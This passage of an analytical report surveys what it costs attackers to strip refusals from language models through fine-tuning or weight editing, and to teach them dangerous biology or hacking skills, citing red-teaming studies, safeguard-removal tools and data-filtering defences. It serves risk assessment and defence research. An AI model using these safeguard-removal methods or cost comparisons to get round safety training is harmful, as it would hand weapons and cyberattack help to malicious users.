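| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | 6 November 2025 | By March 2026, Yoda test | 12 December 2025, Tinker | By March 2026, but slow and without the experts |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 2026 | By July 2026, Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | | By July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026, LMSYS | 27 July 2026, Fireworks, adapters only; 28 August 2026, Applied Compute, full-parameter | 27 July 2026, Miles, adapters only |

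*Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025) gives that model's release date. Hosted training became available 36 days later, and open software that people could run themselves took up to four months. Four months is a maximum because it is counted to March, when Workshop Labs described its work, and somebody else may have succeeded earlier without publishing.

Both lags fell to zero for K3, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. Moonshot AI also gave developers a head start. When it promised to release the weights by 27 July, it already offered K3 on its website and paid service, and it said it was working with companies that run models and with the maintainers of open software. Some of the engineering therefore happened before the date from which tooling lag is counted. Outsiders would probably wait longer for tools that support a model with an equally unusual design if its developer released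 the weights without warning.

There can also be no wait when one company makes both the model and the training service. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines released the weights of its model, Inkling, in July 2026 and offered it for fine-tuning on its training service, Tinker, at launch.

### Why hosted training can come first

A hosted service has to solve each engineering problem only once, for chips it already owns or rents, and all its customers use the result. Fireworks says every model family took extensive engineering work to prepare. One Qwen model with only 35 billion weights had nine faults that produced wrong gradients. Customers never encounter those faults, but people who run their own training software may each have to find and fix them.

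Open software also has to work on many sets of chips and with many versions of other programs. On K3's release day, people could run the model with vLLM only through ready-made packages that bundled exact versions of all the software it needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) attributes this to complicated dependencies, some of which were still unfinished. Training K3 takes even more software than running it. A service can avoid most of these problems by choosing one combination that works and keeping it fixed.

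Adapters also make hosting cheap, because a service can load the original model once and let many customers train different adapters on the same copy. Fireworks charges by the token for work on a shared pool of chips, while someone training alone has to rent enough chips to hold all of K3, even for a short experiment. LMSYS's run on 64 chips lasted twelve hours, which would cost about $2,300 at $3 per chip per hour, and chips that new would probably cost more. A beginner can start with the much shorter run that Fireworks prices at $65.

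A hosted service can screen customers and their data, and Fireworks chose who could join its preview. Lambda, a cloud company that also offers K3, notes that Moonshot's licence has a special clause for businesses that provide the model as a service. Legal terms could therefore delay a host even after its engineers have finished their work.

LMSYS's release-day software let anyone who could get 64 of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips train an adapter for K3 immediately. Self-run training now lags mostly when it updates every weight or uses a modest number of chips.

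Applied Compute's full-parameter service for K3 opened 32 days after the weights came out, although the company specialises in this work. Feng and Bertoncini write that they had to redesign parts of their training stack first. Their changes cut the number of chips needed for each copy of the model in training by about 40 percent. As a test, they trained a coding agent for 50 steps in under a day and matched the performance that a model about a tenth of the size had taken several days to reach. Customers can use those improvements on the company's platform, but people who want to do full-parameter training themselves have only a published description, not working code, and must still do much of the engineering. Fireworks recommends full-parameter training for broad or genuinely new subjects, and adapters for changes in behaviour and style.

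Software for training on few chips is advancing too. In *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, xyzlabs describes a system that ran reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model using one machine with eight B200 chips. Memory use stayed stable, as did the small mismatch between the copy of the model that generates text and the copy being trained. These results suggest that the software works, but they don't show that the model learned anything useful.

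K3 may soon be trainable on a single machine as well. Feng and Bertoncini report that the compressed model fits on one machine of eight B300s, with about 2,160 GB of memory in total. Loading K3 leaves about 600 GB free, slightly more than K2 Thinking leaves on eight H200s, so there should be room for an adapter. Somebody would still have to write software that trains K3 efficiently in that space, as Workshop Labs did for K2 Thinking.

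## What does it cost to remove a model's safeguards?

Published costs of removing a model's safeguards range from under 20 cents to about $4,400. Most cover only chip rental or a training service's fee, not labor. Most of the researchers also seem to have started with software that already worked on their model, so the figures include little of the cost of getting such software to work.

### The first estimates

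The lowest figure, less than $0.20, comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023). The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on a handful of examples, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. OpenAI supplied the hardware and the training software, so that figure is the cost of removing safeguards when someone else has done all the engineering. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a customer can lose some of a model's refusals without intending to.

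In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) described doing this to an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, using one chip and less than $200. That covered renting the chip and generating the training data, but not the researchers' time. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5.

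Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that removing GPT-4's refusals through a hosted service would cost under $245. About $135 of this was for people to write harmful requests, at a student's wage of $17 an hour, and $63 was for the training. Labour was therefore the largest cost, even though the job was very small and needed no engineering. The estimate leaves out the time the researchers spent working out what to do and checking the results.

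### How the price fell to $2.50

Volkov (2024) reports in *Badllama 3* that removing refusals from Meta's Llama 3 took 45 minutes on one chip and cost under $2.50. This model also has 70 billion weights, so the price seems to have fallen about eightyfold in nine months.

Faster software explains part of the fall in cost. Volkov also reused a dataset that Lermen and colleagues had paid to create, along with an older one. Volkov works at Palisade Research, as did two of the three people behind the $200 result, and *Badllama 3* was the third project in a series. The lower price doesn't include the data or experience from the earlier projects.

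Volkov also estimates that the computing needed to remove safeguards fell from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. These figures compare models of similar ability. The 2022 figure is based on a model with 65 billion weights, but by 2024 a model with 8 billion did about as well on a general knowledge test. Much of the reduction therefore came from smaller models catching up with older, larger ones. An attacker who wants the most capable open-weight model doesn't benefit from that part of the reduction.

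By 2026, people without this experience could use software that did the work for them. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports a test that the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, ran that May. The journalists used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to requests about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The article doesn't report how long that alteration took.

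The ten minutes cover only the time taken to run the tool, not the work of its developer, who told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Leaving out that work is reasonable for any model that the tool can handle, because an attacker doesn't have to repeat it. But the ten-minute figure is a poor guide to the work needed for a model that no existing tool supports.

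### FAR.AI's tests on DeepSeek-R1 and hosted models

Shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California, ran a broader test. They fine-tuned an open-weight version of R1 and three closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Illusory Safety*, 2025). Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6 percent on a measure that combines willingness to answer with how specific and convincing the answers are. Afterwards, they refused very few requests, and each scored over 80 percent.

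The full R1 has 671 billion weights, but the team fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight version based on Llama. They tried only prompts on the full model and planned to fine-tune it later. The result therefore shows that the smaller model was easy to change, but not what it would have cost to fine-tune the full model, which is almost ten times the size.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), published by FAR.AI in July, reports an average cost of $50 per training job on a hosted closed model, with each job taking between one and a half and four hours. Training open-weight models with 8 billion weights took about 15 minutes on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, each job would cost $6 even if it used eight chips. The $50 average is at least 250 times what Qi and colleagues paid, partly because some hosts had started to screen training data and getting past the screening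 required larger jobs. The sum is still trivial, but it again excludes the time of specialists who had been studying these attacks for more than a year.

### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3

Two tests in 2026 used models closer in size to the largest open-weight models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April evaluation of Kimi K2.5 by researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a news summary, one tester cut the model's refusals from 100 to 5 percent with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and the model kept its core abilities.

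Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that a hobbyist could afford to remove the safeguards from a trillion-parameter model. Ten hours of labour, at the $100 an hour assumed in the earlier invented example, would bring the total to less than $1,500. Ten hours is far too little time to build a training stack like the one Workshop Labs needed for K2 Thinking, so the tester almost certainly started with working software.

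The most expensive published case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI that needs data-centre hardware. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises a test that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours, worth roughly $4,400, to reduce the model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests from over 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent. It estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200. Z.AI had held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the safeguards, but altered copies appeared within days of the release.

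Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, as Vonk points out, so it benefits from showing that open-weight safeguards are weak. That is a reason for other groups to repeat the test. But Anthropic probably did not exaggerate the price, since a lower one would make the safeguards look weaker.

The table sets the published prices side by side.

| Who and when | Model and number of weights | Money | Time | What the money covers | Measure of success |
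|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, undisclosed | Under $0.20 | – | Hosted training | GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | Under $200 | – | Chip rental and data | Share of requests refused |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, undisclosed | Under $245 | About an hour to write some of the requests | Hosted training, data and some labour | People judged answers to 59 requests |
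| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Under $0.50 | 5 minutes | Chip rental | Software counted attempts to comply |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | Under $2.50 | 45 minutes | Chip rental | Software counted attempts to comply |
| Murphy and colleagues, July 2025 | Closed models, undisclosed | $50 on average | 1.5 to 4 hours | Hosted training | A model rated willingness and quality |
| Murphy and colleagues, July 2025 | Two open models, 8 billion | – | 15 minutes | – | A model rated willingness and quality |
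| Financial Times and Alice, in The Irish Times, 2026 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | – | Under 10 minutes | – | Answers to questions the original refused |
| Tester in an evaluation that Nexairi Mentis describes, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Under $500 | About 10 hours of work | Computing | Share of requests refused |
| Anthropic, in Vonk, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About $4,400, or $1,200 with experience | 2,200 chip-hours, or 600 with experience | Chip rental | Share of requests refused |

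### What the prices leave out

The two figures for GLM-5.3 give a rare measure of how much compute inexperience adds. For the same model and aim, a first attempt uses 1,600 more chip-hours than a practised one, which is almost three quarters of the first attempt's total. The extra hours go to trial and error, which most other estimates omit because the researchers had already done it on earlier projects.

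Inexperience also adds to the cost of wages, because the people running those chips have to be paid. At $100 an hour, one engineer's wages would match the $4,400 after 44 hours. A criminal group starting from nothing could need far longer than Anthropic, which employs some of the most skilled people in the field.

None of these prices include the cost of running the altered model. That cost is small for a small model, but a machine with eight H200 chips, enough to run K2 Thinking, costs $24 an hour at the rate assumed earlier. Renting it for 21 hours costs more than the $500 it took to remove K2.5's safeguards, so running such a model will soon be the larger expense for anyone who uses it regularly.

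An attacker may not need to pay to remove the safeguards. When Anthropic's testers gave the unaltered GLM-5.3 a false cover story, it complied with a simulated attack in 64 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent for the altered copy. A second technique, which requires running the model oneself but doesn't change its weights, worked in 92 percent. The $4,400 therefore partly bought reliability, and a patient attacker could often get the same help from the unaltered model by trying again.

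### Does size raise the price?

Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that safeguards become harder to remove as models grow, and that removing them from the largest models has uncertain results and often leaves the model performing worse. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) compared 24 open models of up to a trillion weights and found that safety training and architecture predicted how susceptible a model was to safeguard removal, while size did not. Both can be right, because a large model's refusals may be no more robust than a small one's even though removing them takes more hardware and engineering.

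*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) presents software that removes a model's safeguards and measures what changes. On a machine with eight H100 chips, the software can handle models with up to roughly 300 billion weights. The FAR.AI specialists still managed to include a Llama model with 405 billion weights, but they had to write separate code for a compressed copy and could use only one of their two removal methods.

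The published costs of removing safeguards don't rise steadily with model size. Removing them cost more for a trillion-parameter model than for Volkov's 70-billion-parameter one, but the two published costs for 70-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of eighty. A team's existing data, software and experience seem to affect its costs at least as much as the size of the model.

Some removal methods edit the weights directly, which avoids the extra memory and many of the software faults that come with training. An attacker still needs software that can load the model and enough chips to check the result. When Anthropic edited GLM-5.3 this way, it used 2,200 chip-hours. Because these methods skip training, the difficulty of training a very large model is only a partial obstacle to removing its refusals.

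Larger models take more work to modify, but they also give an attacker more dangerous ability. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying the share of questions it gets right on a test of weapons-related knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. In biology, the smallest Llama model got about 55 percent of the questions right and the largest about 85 percent. If both complied with 95 percent of dangerous requests, they would score 0.52 and 0.81.

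With their safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so testing only the intact versions would have hidden the difference. The measure is rough because the test consists of harmless multiple-choice questions, and a model that answers them well may still give poor guidance on building a weapon.

Hadley regards size as a logistical barrier that disappears once someone with enough hardware decides to run an altered model for others. In a July 2026 article, he thought a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether the safeguards on the newest and largest releases resist removal. He also wrote there of protections that a determined individual can remove over a weekend. The Kimi K2.5 result is closer to the weekend figure. Anthropic's first attempt on GLM-5.3 would have taken eleven days on an eight-chip machine, which is closer to a few weeks.

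### What a stripped model loses

Removing refusals often does little measurable harm to a model's other abilities. Lermen and colleagues found almost no change on two general tests, and Anthropic found no drop on science questions. Volkov's results for the larger Llama 3 were more mixed. The model's score on mathematics problems fell from 92 percent to 87 with one method and to 84 with another, but did not change with a third.

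Removing a model's safeguards can weaken it in ways that multiple-choice tests don't detect. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning to remove safeguards hardly affected accuracy on their knowledge test. But when the models answered harmless trivia questions in their own words, another AI model's ratings of the answers fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and the team's method of directly editing the weights caused almost none. The largest models may therefore be harder to alter but lose less ability when their safeguards are removed.

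If removing safeguards makes a model's answers worse, how much that matters depends on the use. Someone who wants abusive messages or a crude scam can tolerate clumsy answers, but a long technical project may fail because of one wrong step. Removing safeguards also can't give a model knowledge that its developer kept out of the training data. Adding that knowledge takes a different and more expensive kind of fine-tuning.

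### Why an uploader's claim is not a test

People who share altered models often label them as free of refusals. The label describes what the uploader was trying to do, and perhaps that the software finished without an error, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves. When Hadley's organisation tested two publicly available models with their safeguards removed on requests related to terrorism, one complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent.

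Even a measured refusal rate can mislead. Volkov warns that the standard measure counts any attempt to reply, so a model that produced gibberish could get a high score. In one of FAR.AI's experiments with the smaller R1, the altered model refused only 1.7 percent of requests and scored over 93 percent for harmfulness, higher than the version the team chose to report. But when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that the training had eliminated the model's reasoning and made its responses much worse, so an uploader who relied only on the scores would have advertised the weaker model.

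Results on familiar requests may not carry over to new ones either. Zhan and colleagues' altered GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 95 percent of their main test requests, which came from the same sources as its training data. They then wrote 16 harder requests, and the model refused 6 of them until they prompted it over several messages.

The original model's behavior also matters. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, which the Financial Times later altered in ten minutes, already complied with far more dangerous requests than other models in its family. Some of what an altered copy does may therefore not result from the alteration.

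Official tests of unaltered models don't fill this gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI tested it only with prompts, and notes that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

A better test would give the same unfamiliar requests to the original model and the altered copy, and have experts check whether the answers are correct. Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. He wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with such a test, although OpenAI had published one for gpt-oss in 2025.

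## Is it harder to teach a model new dangerous skills than to remove its refusals?

Teaching a model a new dangerous skill is usually harder than removing its refusals. A model that refuses a request can often already answer it, so an attacker only has to change how it responds. Teaching it something it doesn't know takes expert data, practice tasks that can be marked reliably, longer training runs and people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most of this extra difficulty is unrelated to training software.

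### Behaviour and knowledge

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability gained in pre-training is extremely hard to remove. Safety training mostly leaves the capability in place and makes the model less likely to use it. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore needs to teach the model very little.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's propensities, such as a readiness to go along with harmful requests, from its knowledge. Unlike a propensity, scientific and engineering knowledge depends on precise facts, which they suspect a model learns from a small share of its training documents. If those documents are missing, an attacker has to supply the knowledge some other way.

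One way to teach a model a new skill is to train it on correct worked examples, which somebody has to write or collect. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used about 10,000 of them to improve DeepSeek-V4-Pro at operations research, whereas Qi and colleagues needed only a handful of examples to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs fewer worked answers but requires a reliable way to mark the model's attempts. The model also has to solve the problems sometimes, because if it always fails, there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

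### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tested both kinds of malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues used the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion weights. They made one version without refusals, one with extra training in biology and one with extra training in hacking. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat such tests as necessary before any open-weight release.

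Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $6.3 million at $3 an hour. That is also a seven-figure sum, so this attacker might have mainly lacked the expertise to make such a run succeed, rather than the money.

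The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own software. For the biology version, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while working on biology problems. They took problems from public collections and OpenAI's own, and made others with the help of o3, a stronger closed model. They compared the trained model with o3, human experts and three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

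| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
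| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The fine-tuned model did well on written knowledge but fell short of experts at laboratory troubleshooting, even though the team had made training data specifically for that weakness. On four more tests, run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, the model on average did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1.

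Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. The released model had scored zero on the long written answers only because it refused to give them. Much of the measured gain therefore came from removing refusals, which is easier than teaching new skills, and the specialist training added less.

The comparison also favours gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models and mostly tested them without a browser. Even so, OpenAI found that at least one of them came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. An attacker at the time could have got similar help by downloading a different model and getting round its refusals.

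### The hacking results

For the hacking version, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on those. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps. Every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints.

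Removing refusals could not help here, because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The browser hardly helped either, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on this kind of work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred puzzles made little difference.

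The team tried several other ways to improve the hacking score, and none added more than four percentage points. Giving the model more tries at each puzzle would eventually raise the score further, and they estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

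Teaching skills to a finished model can work, despite this poor result. LMSYS's short run made Kimi K3 much better at competition mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and the score had room to rise. How much an attacker can add probably depends on how much room for improvement the developer left.

### What the study assumed away

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the company's High capability level in biology or hacking. In biology, a model at that level gives novices enough help to create known biological threats.

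The study assumed almost no engineering difficulties, so it estimates the most an attacker could achieve but provides little evidence of how many people could come close. A typical attacker would probably achieve less, but the study can't show how much less because nobody repeated the training with ordinary tools and staff.

The ceiling may also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited specialist data and used simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed before pre-training. A determined state laboratory could try more data, better tools and those documents.

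Gpt-oss is a poor test of how hard it is to train a very large model, because its released, compressed form fits on a single 80 GB chip. An attacker would run into many more software bugs with Kimi K3.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent requests, but not to its request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them with METR, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned model came to them.

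METR also notes that its review did not cover better-resourced groups. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the weights. The start-up would have the data and experts that most attackers lack, and anyone could download the result. An attacker with no skill in training models could end up with a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

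### What has changed since 2025

gpt-oss and o3 are now far behind the best models. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level. They also worried that a series of releases could reach that level gradually, with each one seeming harmless compared with the one before.

AI models' hacking ability has risen quickly. Irregular, a company that tests this ability, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of its long tests. It found Kimi K3 much more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models it had tested before. Still, in one evaluation K3 did relevant work on finding vulnerabilities but never turned that work into a confirmed breach.

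Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on both individual hacking skills and long attacks on simulated networks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the institute's finding that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far through one simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. Open-weight models were further behind on these long attacks than on individual skills.

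In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the tests.

Someone who wants this kind of help from K3 may therefore not need to remove its safeguards or give it specialist training. The difficulty of teaching a model new skills protects people only from skills the model lacks at release. A developer's next release can improve hacking ability much more than OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and an attacker pays only to run the model.

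### Keeping the knowledge out

Developers can try to keep dangerous material out of training, so that an attacker would have to teach the model new skills rather than only remove its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on the same text after software had removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents used in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

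The researchers tested the models with harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 24,453 scientific documents. After up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored lower on the questions than the ordinary model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened a rival safeguard.

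Mild filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI removed hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues still found that it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard reduced this ability, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. The model would still save an attacker time and might explain a passage the attacker couldn't follow.

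### What $200 of training leaves out

The attack on the filtered models ran for about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, that comes to $102, and a later estimate is about $200. At either price, the best available protection sounds trivial to break.

But the $200 attack did not restore all the missing knowledge, and the cost of one that would is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing might not cost much more, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

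The estimate also leaves out the cost of the data. O'Brien and colleagues say it cost over $200,000 to create the documents and test questions they used, about a thousand times the computing estimate. An attacker wouldn't need the test questions, and the researchers suggest that collecting good training data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. However, their documents were fairly harmless. Dangerous material would take rarer expertise to write, and an attacker would need to have that expertise or find experts willing to help.

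This barrier could also fall, because anyone who assembled such a collection could share it as easily as a set of weights. Other AI models can also write some of the material, as o3 did for OpenAI. In either case, the attacker would still have to judge whether the material is correct.

The $200 also excludes labour and software. A model with 6.9 billion weights fits on ordinary hardware, and common libraries handle it well. The table uses the earlier prices for training Kimi K2 models, which have about a trillion weights, to estimate the cost of training on the same 300 million tokens.

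| Way of training on 300 million tokens | Computing or service cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion-weight model on two H200 chips | $102 to $200 | 17 hours |
| K2 Thinking with Workshop Labs' software | $300 | 12.5 hours |
| Kimi K2.6 on Tinker | $1,450 | – |
| K2 Thinking with Hugging Face libraries, experts untrained | $5,500 | 9.5 days |

With good software, the larger model costs little more to train, partly because each token uses only a small share of its weights. Poor software adds about $5,200 and nine days, which is a nuisance, but the data costs much more, at tens of thousands of dollars. These figures assume that a trillion-parameter model would need the same amount of text as the smaller one, which nobody has tested.

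### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Two studies that used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge give conflicting signs. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on text from which they had removed individual medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model did only as well in medicine as a model trained on unfiltered text could have done with about one seven-thousandth of the computing.

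Larger filtered models also needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pre-training compute, to regain the missing knowledge and catch up with unfiltered ones. Pre-training compute grows with the model, so this fine-tuning can still take more compute in total for a larger model, but the protection grows more slowly than the compute used in pre-training.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering whole documents gave much weaker protection. Its filtered model, with about a billion weights, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood 3,000 times as much training. But the two studies measured different things, and a model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and so predict them better, long before it can answer difficult questions about medicine.

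Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence. Throughout pre-training, they regularly made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. Recovery then took 2.1 million tokens of text, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, with 113 million weights, the second defence only tripled the amount needed. The trend is encouraging, but 2.1 million tokens is only about two thousand short documents, and the largest model in the study was more than a thousand times smaller than K3.

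### Has hosted reinforcement learning narrowed the gap?

Hosted training services now give ordinary customers part of OpenAI's advantage. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues could assume that only a sophisticated attacker would have strong reinforcement learning software. A year later, Fireworks offered training runs on Kimi K3 for $65 each. At that price, $1 million, the low end of the budget they assumed for the attacker, would pay for about 15,000 runs.

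*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can undermine the safeguards of any model, even a closed one, if its owner offers fine-tuning as a service. Its evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who removed refusals but didn't try to add a skill. Zhan and colleagues, and Murphy and colleagues, also aimed to remove refusals when they used hosted services. These attacks show that a customer can change a hosted model's behaviour cheaply, but not that the customer could teach it a dangerous subject.

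A customer still has to provide the problems and a way to mark the answers. A computer could mark Fireworks' demonstration puzzles, and when the AI judge for the joke-writing adapter marked a few answers wrongly, the result was at worst weak jokes. However, a judge that rewards plausible but wrong laboratory advice would train the model to give more of it.

Marking a model's biology answers well takes a lot of work, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures from their own laboratory work and devised three questions for each, making 156 in total. Other experts checked the questions, and another group of 12 took the test to set a standard for comparison. Those questions were for measuring a model, and training one would take many more. Even with more questions, the marking would cover only what a model can write, and finding out whether its advice works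 requires a laboratory.

Grading a model's attempts is much easier in hacking than in biology, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice machine succeeded. An attacker can also reuse puzzles from public competitions, as OpenAI did. Hosted reinforcement learning has therefore probably narrowed the gap in difficulty between teaching new skills and removing refusals most in hacking, provided the service accepts the attacker as a customer and allows the training. In biology, an attacker who rents the best training service still needs an expert to identify the model's mistakes.

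## Does every attacker have to do the engineering?

Only the first person has to do the engineering, provided they share the result. Everyone else can download a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, or pay a company to run it. They then depend on websites and companies that could refuse to serve them, but there is little sign so far that many refuse.

### Paying once

Suppose removing a very large model's safeguards costs $50,000 in chips, labour and failed attempts, which is over ten times the value of Anthropic's chip time for GLM-5.3. If 10,000 people use the result, that is $5 per user. Worse software might raise the cost to $500,000, or $50 per user. People who download a free copy pay nothing, because the uploader has covered the full cost.

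If the training costs *F*, *N* people use the resulting model, and each spends *u* on running it, the cost per user is *F*/*N* + *u*. Engineering difficulties in training raise *F* but not *u*, so they add little to the cost per user when *N* is large.

Difficulty can still help by making it less likely that anyone removes a model's safeguards at all. Suppose 1,000 people could remove the safeguards from a certain model, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so within a year and sharing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is over 99 percent. If difficulty cuts the number of capable people to 100, the chance falls to 39 percent, and with only 10 it is about 5 percent. So the number of people who can still do the work matters more than how hard it would be for a typical attacker.

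The people who do the engineering don't have to be attackers. The developer of one widely used tool for removing models' restrictions told NPR that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable and fears a future in which only the powerful have unrestricted models. Someone with that motive may do the engineering for free and publish the result, which criminals can download too.

### How many stripped copies are there?

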